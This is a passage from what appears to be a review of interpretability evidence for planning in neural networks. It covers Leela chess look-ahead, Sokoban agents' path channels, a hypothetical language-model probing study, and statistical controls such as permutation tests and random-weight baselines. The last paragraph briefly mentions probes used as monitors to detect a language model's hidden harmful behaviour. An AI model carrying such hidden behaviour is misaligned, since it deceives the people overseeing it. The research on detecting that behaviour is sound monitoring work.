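The winning chances are a better objection, but they do not show that Leela missed the mate. The estimate has to allow for the moves that Leela might actually play. Suppose Leela gives 40% probability to the winning move, which leads to a position it rates as a 95% win, and divides the rest among moves that lead to positions it rates as a 3% win. The average is

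0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.03 ≈ 0.40

Leela would count as having solved this problem because the winning move is its most probable one, but its estimate would still be only 40%. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested whether Leela's estimates behave like such an average. On 8,648 puzzles that Leela failed, its estimated winning chance averaged 21.6%, close to the 23.0% average calculated from its possible moves. So a low estimate mainly indicates that Leela did not strongly prefer the winning move. That would be strange after a complete and reliable calculation, but not after a partial or uncertain one.

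Jenner replied that many of the composed problems were probably too hard for Leela, which got the first move right partly by luck because the move looked natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the small network could solve. The critic had considered using the same filter but expected readers to object that it selected problems that networks do badly on.

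Some of Sandmann and colleagues' results fit Jenner's reply. On Lichess puzzles chosen with a small network, Leela's average winning chance was 63.0% for those it solved and 21.6% for those it failed, a much wider gap than the one between 40% and 30% in the composed problems. But Jenner's criteria admit a solved puzzle only if Leela gives the right move at least 50% probability, which by itself raises the average, so part of the gap comes from the selection.

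The critic conceded that the composed problems could not exclude a mixture in which Leela relies mainly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps, but still thought they ruled out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. Jenner did not accept that last conclusion, though he thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. He also doubted that there is a clear boundary between pattern recognition and look-ahead. Leela is far from both extremes, a table that lists a move for every position and a program that tries every line without any chess knowledge.

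### Different mechanisms for different puzzles

If Leela had one general procedure for looking ahead, it should use that procedure in every kind of tactical puzzle. The original results already gave some reason to doubt that it does. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. This happens in only 47% of the unfiltered puzzles, so filtering with the small network had produced a collection dominated by sacrifices. In the other 17% of filtered puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and the important connection in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined.

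*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In 112 puzzles, the player's first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square, and the player's follow-up lands elsewhere. In 123 puzzles, all three squares differ, and in 122 puzzles, the follow-up lands where the opponent has just moved. Patching the follow-up square had the strongest effect in 112 puzzles, a weaker effect in 123 and the weakest in 122. The head in layer 12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, especially those ending in checkmate, but no single head mattered much in the other two groups.

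This looks more like a set of specialised mechanisms than one procedure. But Cruz also found that the same arrangement of squares has similar effects later in the line. Puzzles in which the third, fourth and fifth moves follow the 112 arrangement depend strongly on the square of the fifth move, and the same head sometimes carries information from that square back to the first. Storing each sequence separately would not obviously explain this reuse. Perhaps Leela has learned a few tactical steps that each work at several depths. For the seventh move, the patching effects were small and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network.

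The opponent's moves are a clearer case of information that a probe can read but that Leela has not been shown to use. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, Cruz could predict the landing squares of both sides' moves with high accuracy. Patching the opponent's landing squares had no clear effect in any group of puzzles where those squares differed from the player's. When the network had random weights, the probe still did notably better on the opponent's first reply than on later moves, so some of its success on that reply may not reflect anything Leela learned.

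Jenner and colleagues point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply may not lower the log odds of the player's first move, even if the network is looking ahead. A winning move has to work against the best reply, so it should look at least as good when the network evaluates only weaker ones. A patch that made the network evaluate the move against a stronger reply than the real one would be a better test.

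Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela's output did not clearly favour either of two first moves. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the other line's first move more probable. This would be expected if Leela were comparing the two lines, a possibility the original study had not tested. However, each group of puzzles contained only 36 to 111 examples. Cruz still concludes that one cannot tell from the experiments whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

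### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

Jenner's method requires puzzles that Leela solves, since otherwise the researchers would not know which line to look for. Sandmann and colleagues instead tested what Leela would play if it stopped early. They switched off the layers after a chosen point and applied the network's move-choosing output to the activations at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten", the correct move was the most probable one at some intermediate layer but not at the end. In one of them, the winning rook capture had a probability of 88% at layer 10 but 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move was more probable.

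They repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead. Patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. Setting the single connection in layer 12 to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

At least some of the forgotten solutions have a simpler explanation than look-ahead. The middle layers play poorly, with layer 10 rated 1,082 in the researchers' tournament compared with 2,268 for the full network, and the earlier layers favour aggressive moves. About 78% of the correct moves were captures and 77% were checks, so a layer biased towards captures and checks would often pick the solution without any look-ahead.

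To test this, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move was still the most probable just before the last layer. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting the connection with the most attention among the others in the same head did so in 5.8%. Cutting the corresponding connection in a second head as well raised these figures to 44.4% and 7.5%. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of these intermediate solutions. The true share could be higher, because the information can also travel by other routes, but recognised patterns may have been enough in the rest.

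The researchers attribute the final mistake to a learned preference for safe play. They used scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish to measure how strongly each layer favours moves that improve the king's safety or reduce the opponent's threats. They found that this preference grows in the late layers. They then calculated the direction in the layer 13 activations that most increases the preference for reducing threats, and steered Leela the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, using a steering strength chosen on other puzzles.

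Steering in random directions worked much less well, but the recovery rate overstates how many solutions Leela had calculated and then suppressed. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, so almost any push towards aggressive play should help. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 34.4% of those where the answer had not appeared at any layer, so it cannot have been releasing a suppressed solution. It recovered a higher share of the forgotten puzzles in that set, 62.4%, but this may only be because their solutions already had a higher probability.

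The forgotten puzzles strengthen the case for look-ahead because they show that Leela's representation of the follow-up is not just a consequence of its final choice. In solved puzzles, Leela might choose its move by recognising a pattern and then represent the follow-up simply because it usually comes next. In forgotten puzzles, Leela ends up ranking a different move higher, but information about the correct line's follow-up still supports the correct first move.

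Finding a mechanism is not enough to predict behaviour. Someone who knew only the probing and patching results would expect Leela to play the winning move, and would be wrong in all 8,648 puzzles. Measuring effects in log odds can hide this gap. In one forgotten checkmate, cutting the connection in layer 12 reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The log odds fell by 1.79, about as much as the average effect that supported the original claim, although Leela would not have played the move either way. An intervention can therefore show that look-ahead influences the probabilities even when something else determines which move Leela plays.

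### Routes across a Sokoban board

The evidence for planning is more complete in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied agents with the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture, which runs three recurrent layers three times before each move. Each layer has separate activations for every square of the board and applies the same weights at every square.

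Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". At each layer, the smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for the square being predicted and had 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to compute a route themselves.

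As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the agent's board input instead of its activations. The probes on activations did far better. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input of both kinds of probe helped the baseline significantly but barely helped the activation probes, so the agent stores most of the information about a square's future in the activations for that square.

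The baseline is weak, however, because a probe that reads one square, or even nine, has no information about boxes and walls elsewhere on the board. The agent's activation at the same square can contain information from the whole board. The comparison therefore shows that the agent has combined this information usefully, but not that it has chosen a route. A baseline that read the whole board would be stronger, although a predictor good enough to match the agent on hard levels might have to plan a route itself.

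A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and applied the probes after each round. The board did not change during this time, so a predictor that used only the board would have been equally accurate after every round, but the probes on activations became more accurate. This may be because more information about the board reached each square with every round, but the decoded routes also changed in ways that suggest planning. In one example, the decoded route for a box was short at first, then changed to a longer one when the short route turned out to be blocked.

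DRC agents also solve more levels when they have extra time before moving. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites an improvement of 4.7% when an agent processes the first board ten times. During training, the agent that Bush and colleagues studied began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could decode its routes well. Many abilities improve during training, so this correlation alone would be weak evidence of planning.

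The interventions are more convincing. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an intervention that just damaged its play would not count. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar size as the control.

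| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between sets. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 originals. They also applied the "never" vectors at every step, so the agent may have treated those squares as blocked and gone around them without planning ahead. But in the examples they show, the decoded route changed throughout the level, including at squares they had not altered.

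### From routes to the weights that build them

None of these experiments explains how the agent finds a route, so a sceptic could still suppose that it recognises familiar layouts. Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC agent and traced part of the computation to its weights. The agent has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of the 96 channels, a high number at a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction, or in one of several. The researchers call these path channels and could read the agent's route from them without training a probe.

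They tested the channels by erasing what each had stored from earlier steps while letting the agent recompute it from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also tried erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, and the drop was still 41.3%. So the agent relies on routes it worked out earlier rather than only reacting to the board at each step.

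Changing the channels also changed the agent's next move at least as reliably as using vectors from trained probes. Changing the channels that represent box movements produced the desired move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute these lower scores to having included cases where the agent was pushing a box, when the channels for its own movements don't matter.

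The weights between path channels extend a route one square at a time. If the channel for "right" is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square to the right, which is where a box pushed right would land. Some weights extend routes forwards from the boxes, and others extend them backwards from the targets. Another set allows a route to turn, but these weights are smaller, so the agent tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that a different route can replace it.

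This is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than a successful probe, because the weights contain part of the rule for what happens after a push. Stored layouts are also an unlikely explanation, because the same small set of weights works at every square and the agent can therefore assemble routes it has never seen. The researchers used this to predict how to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

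The account is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels. They separately trained four other agents with the same architecture and found similar channels and weights in them. The two Sokoban studies share an author, so they are not fully independent, but they used different agents and different ways of showing the board.

The Sokoban agent's architecture probably makes planning easier to learn and to find. It gives every square its own activations, reuses the same weights across the board, and lets the agent compute for longer before it moves. Leela also has separate activations for every square, but it passes each board through its 15 layers only once, so researchers cannot test whether extra computation improves its predictions of later moves.

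## Which controls to run, and in what order

The Sokoban studies are convincing because several tests with different weaknesses produced the same result. Researchers studying language models have rarely run that many tests on one claim. The order of the tests matters because an early mistake affects every later result. A hypothetical study shows how a claim can change as the tests are run.

Suppose a language model solves word problems that end by taking a fraction of a total, such as a quarter of 80 tickets. Both 80 ÷ 4 and 80 × 0.25 are correct last steps. Solutions that end in multiplication usually convert the fraction to a decimal a step or two earlier. A researcher has 1,000 problems, five from each of 200 worksheets, and the model ends half of its solutions with division and half with multiplication. The researcher trains linear probes to predict which a solution will end with, one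 probe for each of the last ten prompt tokens in each of 40 layers. The best of these 400 probes is 81% accurate before the model has written anything, and the researcher concludes that the model plans its last step.

### How much evidence there is

Problems from the same worksheet share a layout and some wording, so the researcher keeps all of a worksheet's problems on the same side of every split and repeats the search. This lowers the best score from 81% to 74%.

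The shared wording also makes the remaining score less certain. If n examples come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With ρ at 0.5, 200 problems in groups of five are worth about 67. A 95% interval around a score of 70% then extends about 11 points each way instead of 6.

Problems on the same worksheet are not independent, so the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole worksheets, not single problems. Ma and Rui resampled pairs of first lines for the same reason, and their interval for Gemma-3-27B at layer 33 was 48% to 78%. Treating all 100 second lines as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 53% to 72%. They drew 10,000 resamples, but resampling five pairs can produce only 126 different samples, so more draws cannot make up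 for having so few pairs.

Jung and colleagues resampled whole stories and gave each story equal weight, however many events it contained. In each resample, they scored every predictor on the same stories, so an unusually predictable set could not favour one predictor. They did not retrain the probes for each resample, so their intervals leave out variation from training on different stories.

The unit also depends on the claim. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model, but models from the same family are probably not fully independent because they resemble each other. The 23 models that Maar and colleagues steered come from only four families.

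### The best of 400 probes

Suppose all 400 probes were useless, with a true accuracy of 0.5 and independent results. If the researcher tested each on 200 independent examples, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035. The best of 400 such scores is on average about three standard deviations above the mean:

0.5 + 3 × 0.035 ≈ 0.60

If the researcher had tested only that probe, the p-value (the probability of scoring at least that well by chance) would be below 0.003. But a search through 400 useless probes would produce a score that high more than half the time.

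Nested selection avoids this problem by choosing the layer and position on one set of worksheets, then scoring the chosen pair once on another. In the invented study, the probe that scored 74% on the validation worksheets scores 70% on 40 new ones. When examples are scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which tests on each group of worksheets in turn and repeats the choice of layer and position on the other groups. The score then describes the search procedure rather than a particular layer, because different rounds may choose different layers.

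A permutation test measures how well the search does when the labels have no connection to the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels, keeping each worksheet's five labels together, then retrains all 400 probes and records the best validation score. Shuffling the labels for the winning probe alone would be a mistake, because it would compare the best of 400 scores with a score that was not selected from many.

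In 99 shuffled searches, the best score averages 64% and never exceeds 71%. The average is above 60% because grouped problems provide less evidence than independent ones, although similar results in neighbouring layers pull it down somewhat. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled searches that did at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffled searches)

which is 0.01 here. The last step is therefore decodable at the end of the prompt, and luck in the search does not explain the result.

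Jung and colleagues chose each model's layer on validation stories before scoring it on the test stories. They also corrected for 120 comparisons using Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For the next event, all eight comparisons between activations and text had a corrected p-value of 0.012, the lowest possible with their 10,000 resamples.

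Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes one token later and reported the gap at the layer where it was largest. They calculated its interval as if they had chosen that layer in advance. The gap of 0.38 in the largest Gemma-3 model is too big to be explained by this choice of layer, but the gap of 0.11 in the smallest is less certain. Their main patching result does not depend on choosing a layer, because they also patched every layer at once.

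They also interpret the gap as emerging with scale in Qwen3 and Llama-3, because its interval includes zero in the smaller models and excludes zero in the largest. Two models can differ in this way even if their gaps are almost the same. A test of the difference between the gaps would be better evidence.

Choices made in a pilot are part of the search too. Jung and colleagues chose OLMo for their main steering experiment because steering had worked on it in the pilot. The main experiment had 100 stories per condition, but its random seeds included all 30 from the pilot, so it was not an independent replication, as they acknowledge. Analyzing only the 70 new seeds would have come closer to one.

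### Networks that cannot plan

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any complete analysis that finds an explanation in a network known to lack the relevant mechanism.

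In the simplest example, uncorrected correlations and a probe both seemed to find the sentiment of film reviews in a BERT model with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes that result, but other cases are harder. Probes on trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Much of the probes' accuracy came from information already in the words rather than from anything BERT had computed.

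In the invented study, the researcher repeats the whole search on 20 copies of the model with random weights, using the same problems and still taking the trained model's endings as labels. The winning probes score between 52% and 63% on the test worksheets, compared with 70% for the trained model. Since none of the 20 reaches 70%, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A probe trained on a control task, which gives each character's name a random ending, scores 56%, so the original probe's selectivity is 14 points. Training seems to have made the last step easier to read from the activations.

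Copies with random weights can't serve as controls for the later tests, because they don't write solutions whose last step could change. A better negative control for those tests is a working model whose last step is not settled in advance. The researcher could train a copy on problems in which an instruction to multiply or divide appears just before the last step and matches the problem's usual ending 70% of the time. A probe at the end of the prompt could still predict the last step correctly about 70% of the time, even though the instruction that determines it has not yet appeared. If the same series of tests finds a plan at the end of the prompt in this copy, the tests are unreliable.

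### From a prediction to an effect

A text-only baseline trained on the same worksheets scores 67%. The probe scores three points higher, with an interval from −6 to 12 points. The researcher can now claim only that the activations at the end of the prompt predict the last step about as well as the wording of the problem does. This result does not rule out a plan, so the researcher goes on to interventions.

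The researcher replaces the whole activation at the last prompt token, in every layer, with the activation from a donor problem that the model ended the other way. The ending changes in 38 of 100 pairs of problems, all from different worksheets. When the donor has the same ending as the original, 9 of 100 endings change anyway, presumably because the patch disturbs the model. Something in the activation therefore affects the last step.

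Ma and Rui used similar controls when they patched the last word of the first line. They replaced the activation with zeros, or with one from a sentence about warm weather, and the target rhyme hardly ever appeared. Jung and colleagues compared their steering direction with one random direction of the same size. This control mattered because the random direction itself reduced the share of social events at the strengths where steering worked. But with only one, they could not measure how much the effects of random directions vary.

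In the hypothetical study, the patch could also affect the ending through the written text, because a model that has written "0.25" will probably multiply by it. The researcher repeats the patch but restores the original text of the earlier steps, so the model writes only the last one. Now 11 endings change with opposite-ending donors and 8 with same-ending donors, which suggests that almost all of the influence depended on the steps in between.

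The model could still be planning backwards if it represents a multiplication and converts the fraction to prepare for it. To test this, the researcher trains a direction for the ending and uses subspace checks to rule out a dormant path. Patching along the direction adds a decimal conversion to 24% of solutions, compared with 4% for random directions of the same size. A direct-effect control shows that the direction does more than raise the score of the words in the conversion.

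Finally, the researcher applies the same patch to problems that mention a fraction but end in an addition. The decimal conversion appears in 22% of these solutions, where it cannot be preparation for a multiplication. The direction seems to encode a preference for decimals. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that the model plans its last step, only the weaker claim that information at the end of the prompt affects whether the model works in decimals, which often determines how the solution ends. If the conversion had appeared only in problems that could end in a multiplication, the claim of backward planning would still stand.

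### When a patch changes nothing

The difference between 11 changes and 8 is a null result. The activation may affect the last step only through the text, or the test may be too weak to detect another route. Running the same test on a network built to plan, as a positive control, helps distinguish these possibilities.

For example, the researcher could train a copy of the model while adding a fixed vector to the activation at the last prompt token in half the problems and subtracting it in the other half. The copy learns to end its solution with a multiplication when the vector is added and a division when it is subtracted, keeping the earlier steps the same. The researcher then knows where the plan is and what it does. If patching changes 80 of 100 endings in this copy, patching would probably have revealed a similar plan in the original model. With 100 pairs, patching would probably still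 miss a plan that decides one ending in twenty, and it could miss one stored across several positions.

Wu and colleagues' random-number task comes close to a positive control, because they designed it to reward preparation and their measure detected that preparation. Ma and Rui's patch at the last word is a partial substitute for a positive control. It worked often enough in Qwen3-32B to make the failed patch at the line break informative. In Qwen3-0.6B, however, it produced the donor's rhyme only 1% of the time, so a failed patch at the line break is little evidence about where, if anywhere, that model represents a rhyme.

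The table lists the controls roughly in the order in which the researcher would need them.

| Control | Rival explanation removed | Rival explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Groups kept on one side of each split | The probe remembers near-copies | New groups share the same cues |
| Shuffled searches and a fresh test set | The winning probe was lucky | The labels follow some other regularity |
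| Random weights | The input and architecture are enough | Training improved the representation of the present |
| Control task | The probe memorises labels | The probe computes the answer by a simple rule |
| Text-only baseline | The cues that the baseline can read | The activations summarise the text better |
| Whole-activation patch with same-ending donors | The information is unused, or any disturbance has the effect | The influence passes through the written steps |
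| Original steps restored | The written steps carry the effect | The activation holds an ingredient of the ending |
| Subspace checks and random directions | The patch opens a dormant path, or any push of that size works | The direction raises a word's score itself |
| Direct-effect control | The direction raises a word's score itself | The direction encodes a topic or habit |
| Same patch where the ending cannot occur | The direction encodes a general habit | The network recognises a familiar pattern |
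| Network built to plan, for null results | The test is too weak | The plan is weaker or more spread out |

### Current recommendations and their cost

Recent reviews mostly agree that researchers should claim no more than their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention shows only that changing the activation changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, not that the researcher has found the mechanism. In the invented study, the 38 changed endings would support a claim only about these word problems and this kind of patch.

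*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) recommends that researchers say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. One assumption of the whole-activation patch is that a donor from another problem changes the ending only because the donor's own ending differs. The donors with the same ending test this, and the nine changes they cause suggest how much of the effect to discount.

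Lin and Liu found that none of ten papers had a section dedicated to such assumptions. Their larger audit found none in 30 papers, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions. The audits are weak evidence of how common the omission is, but the advice does not depend on them.

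The reviews differ more on the resources required. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing findings with random networks, shuffled labels and similar alternatives, and describes this as computationally feasible for large models. Many such comparisons reuse saved activations, and 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Barez and colleagues recommend a broader evaluation that includes repeating analyses with different random seeds and studying whether explanations help people, but they warn that all of this may take too many resources for large studies.

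Both are right, but about different tests. Repeating the invented study's probe search 100 times means fitting 40,000 linear probes to activations already saved. Patching the same 400 places on 100 pairs of problems means generating 40,000 solutions, before any controls. Twenty draws are enough for only one test. With Holm's correction for 120 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/120, which takes at least 2,399 draws. Twenty are enough again if each draw repeats the whole search and keeps only the best result, because that leaves one comparison.

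Positive controls take more compute because they require training a copy of the model. A smaller model may not be a good substitute, since a test that works on it might not work on the model being studied. In Ma and Rui's study, only the largest Gemma-3 model used the rhyme information at the line break.

Some recommendations also conflict with one another. Barez and colleagues suggest removing a component to measure whether it is necessary, but this test can miss a component's importance when another compensates for it. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting just one of them to 0 never changes the output, because the other copy remains, so neither looks necessary. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output. Barez and colleagues also recommend this kind of swap,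 and researchers should run it before concluding that a component does not matter.

They also suggest testing whether a component is sufficient by replacing everything outside it with reference activations. Replacing that much of the network could easily produce activations that never occur normally, which Grant and colleagues advise avoiding. The swap changes less of the network, but it does not show whether the component is sufficient.

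The number of these controls a study needs depends on what the researchers want to claim. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected when a language model's hidden harmful behaviour was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. A monitor like this needs fresh test data and realistic negative examples, but it can give a useful warning even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.
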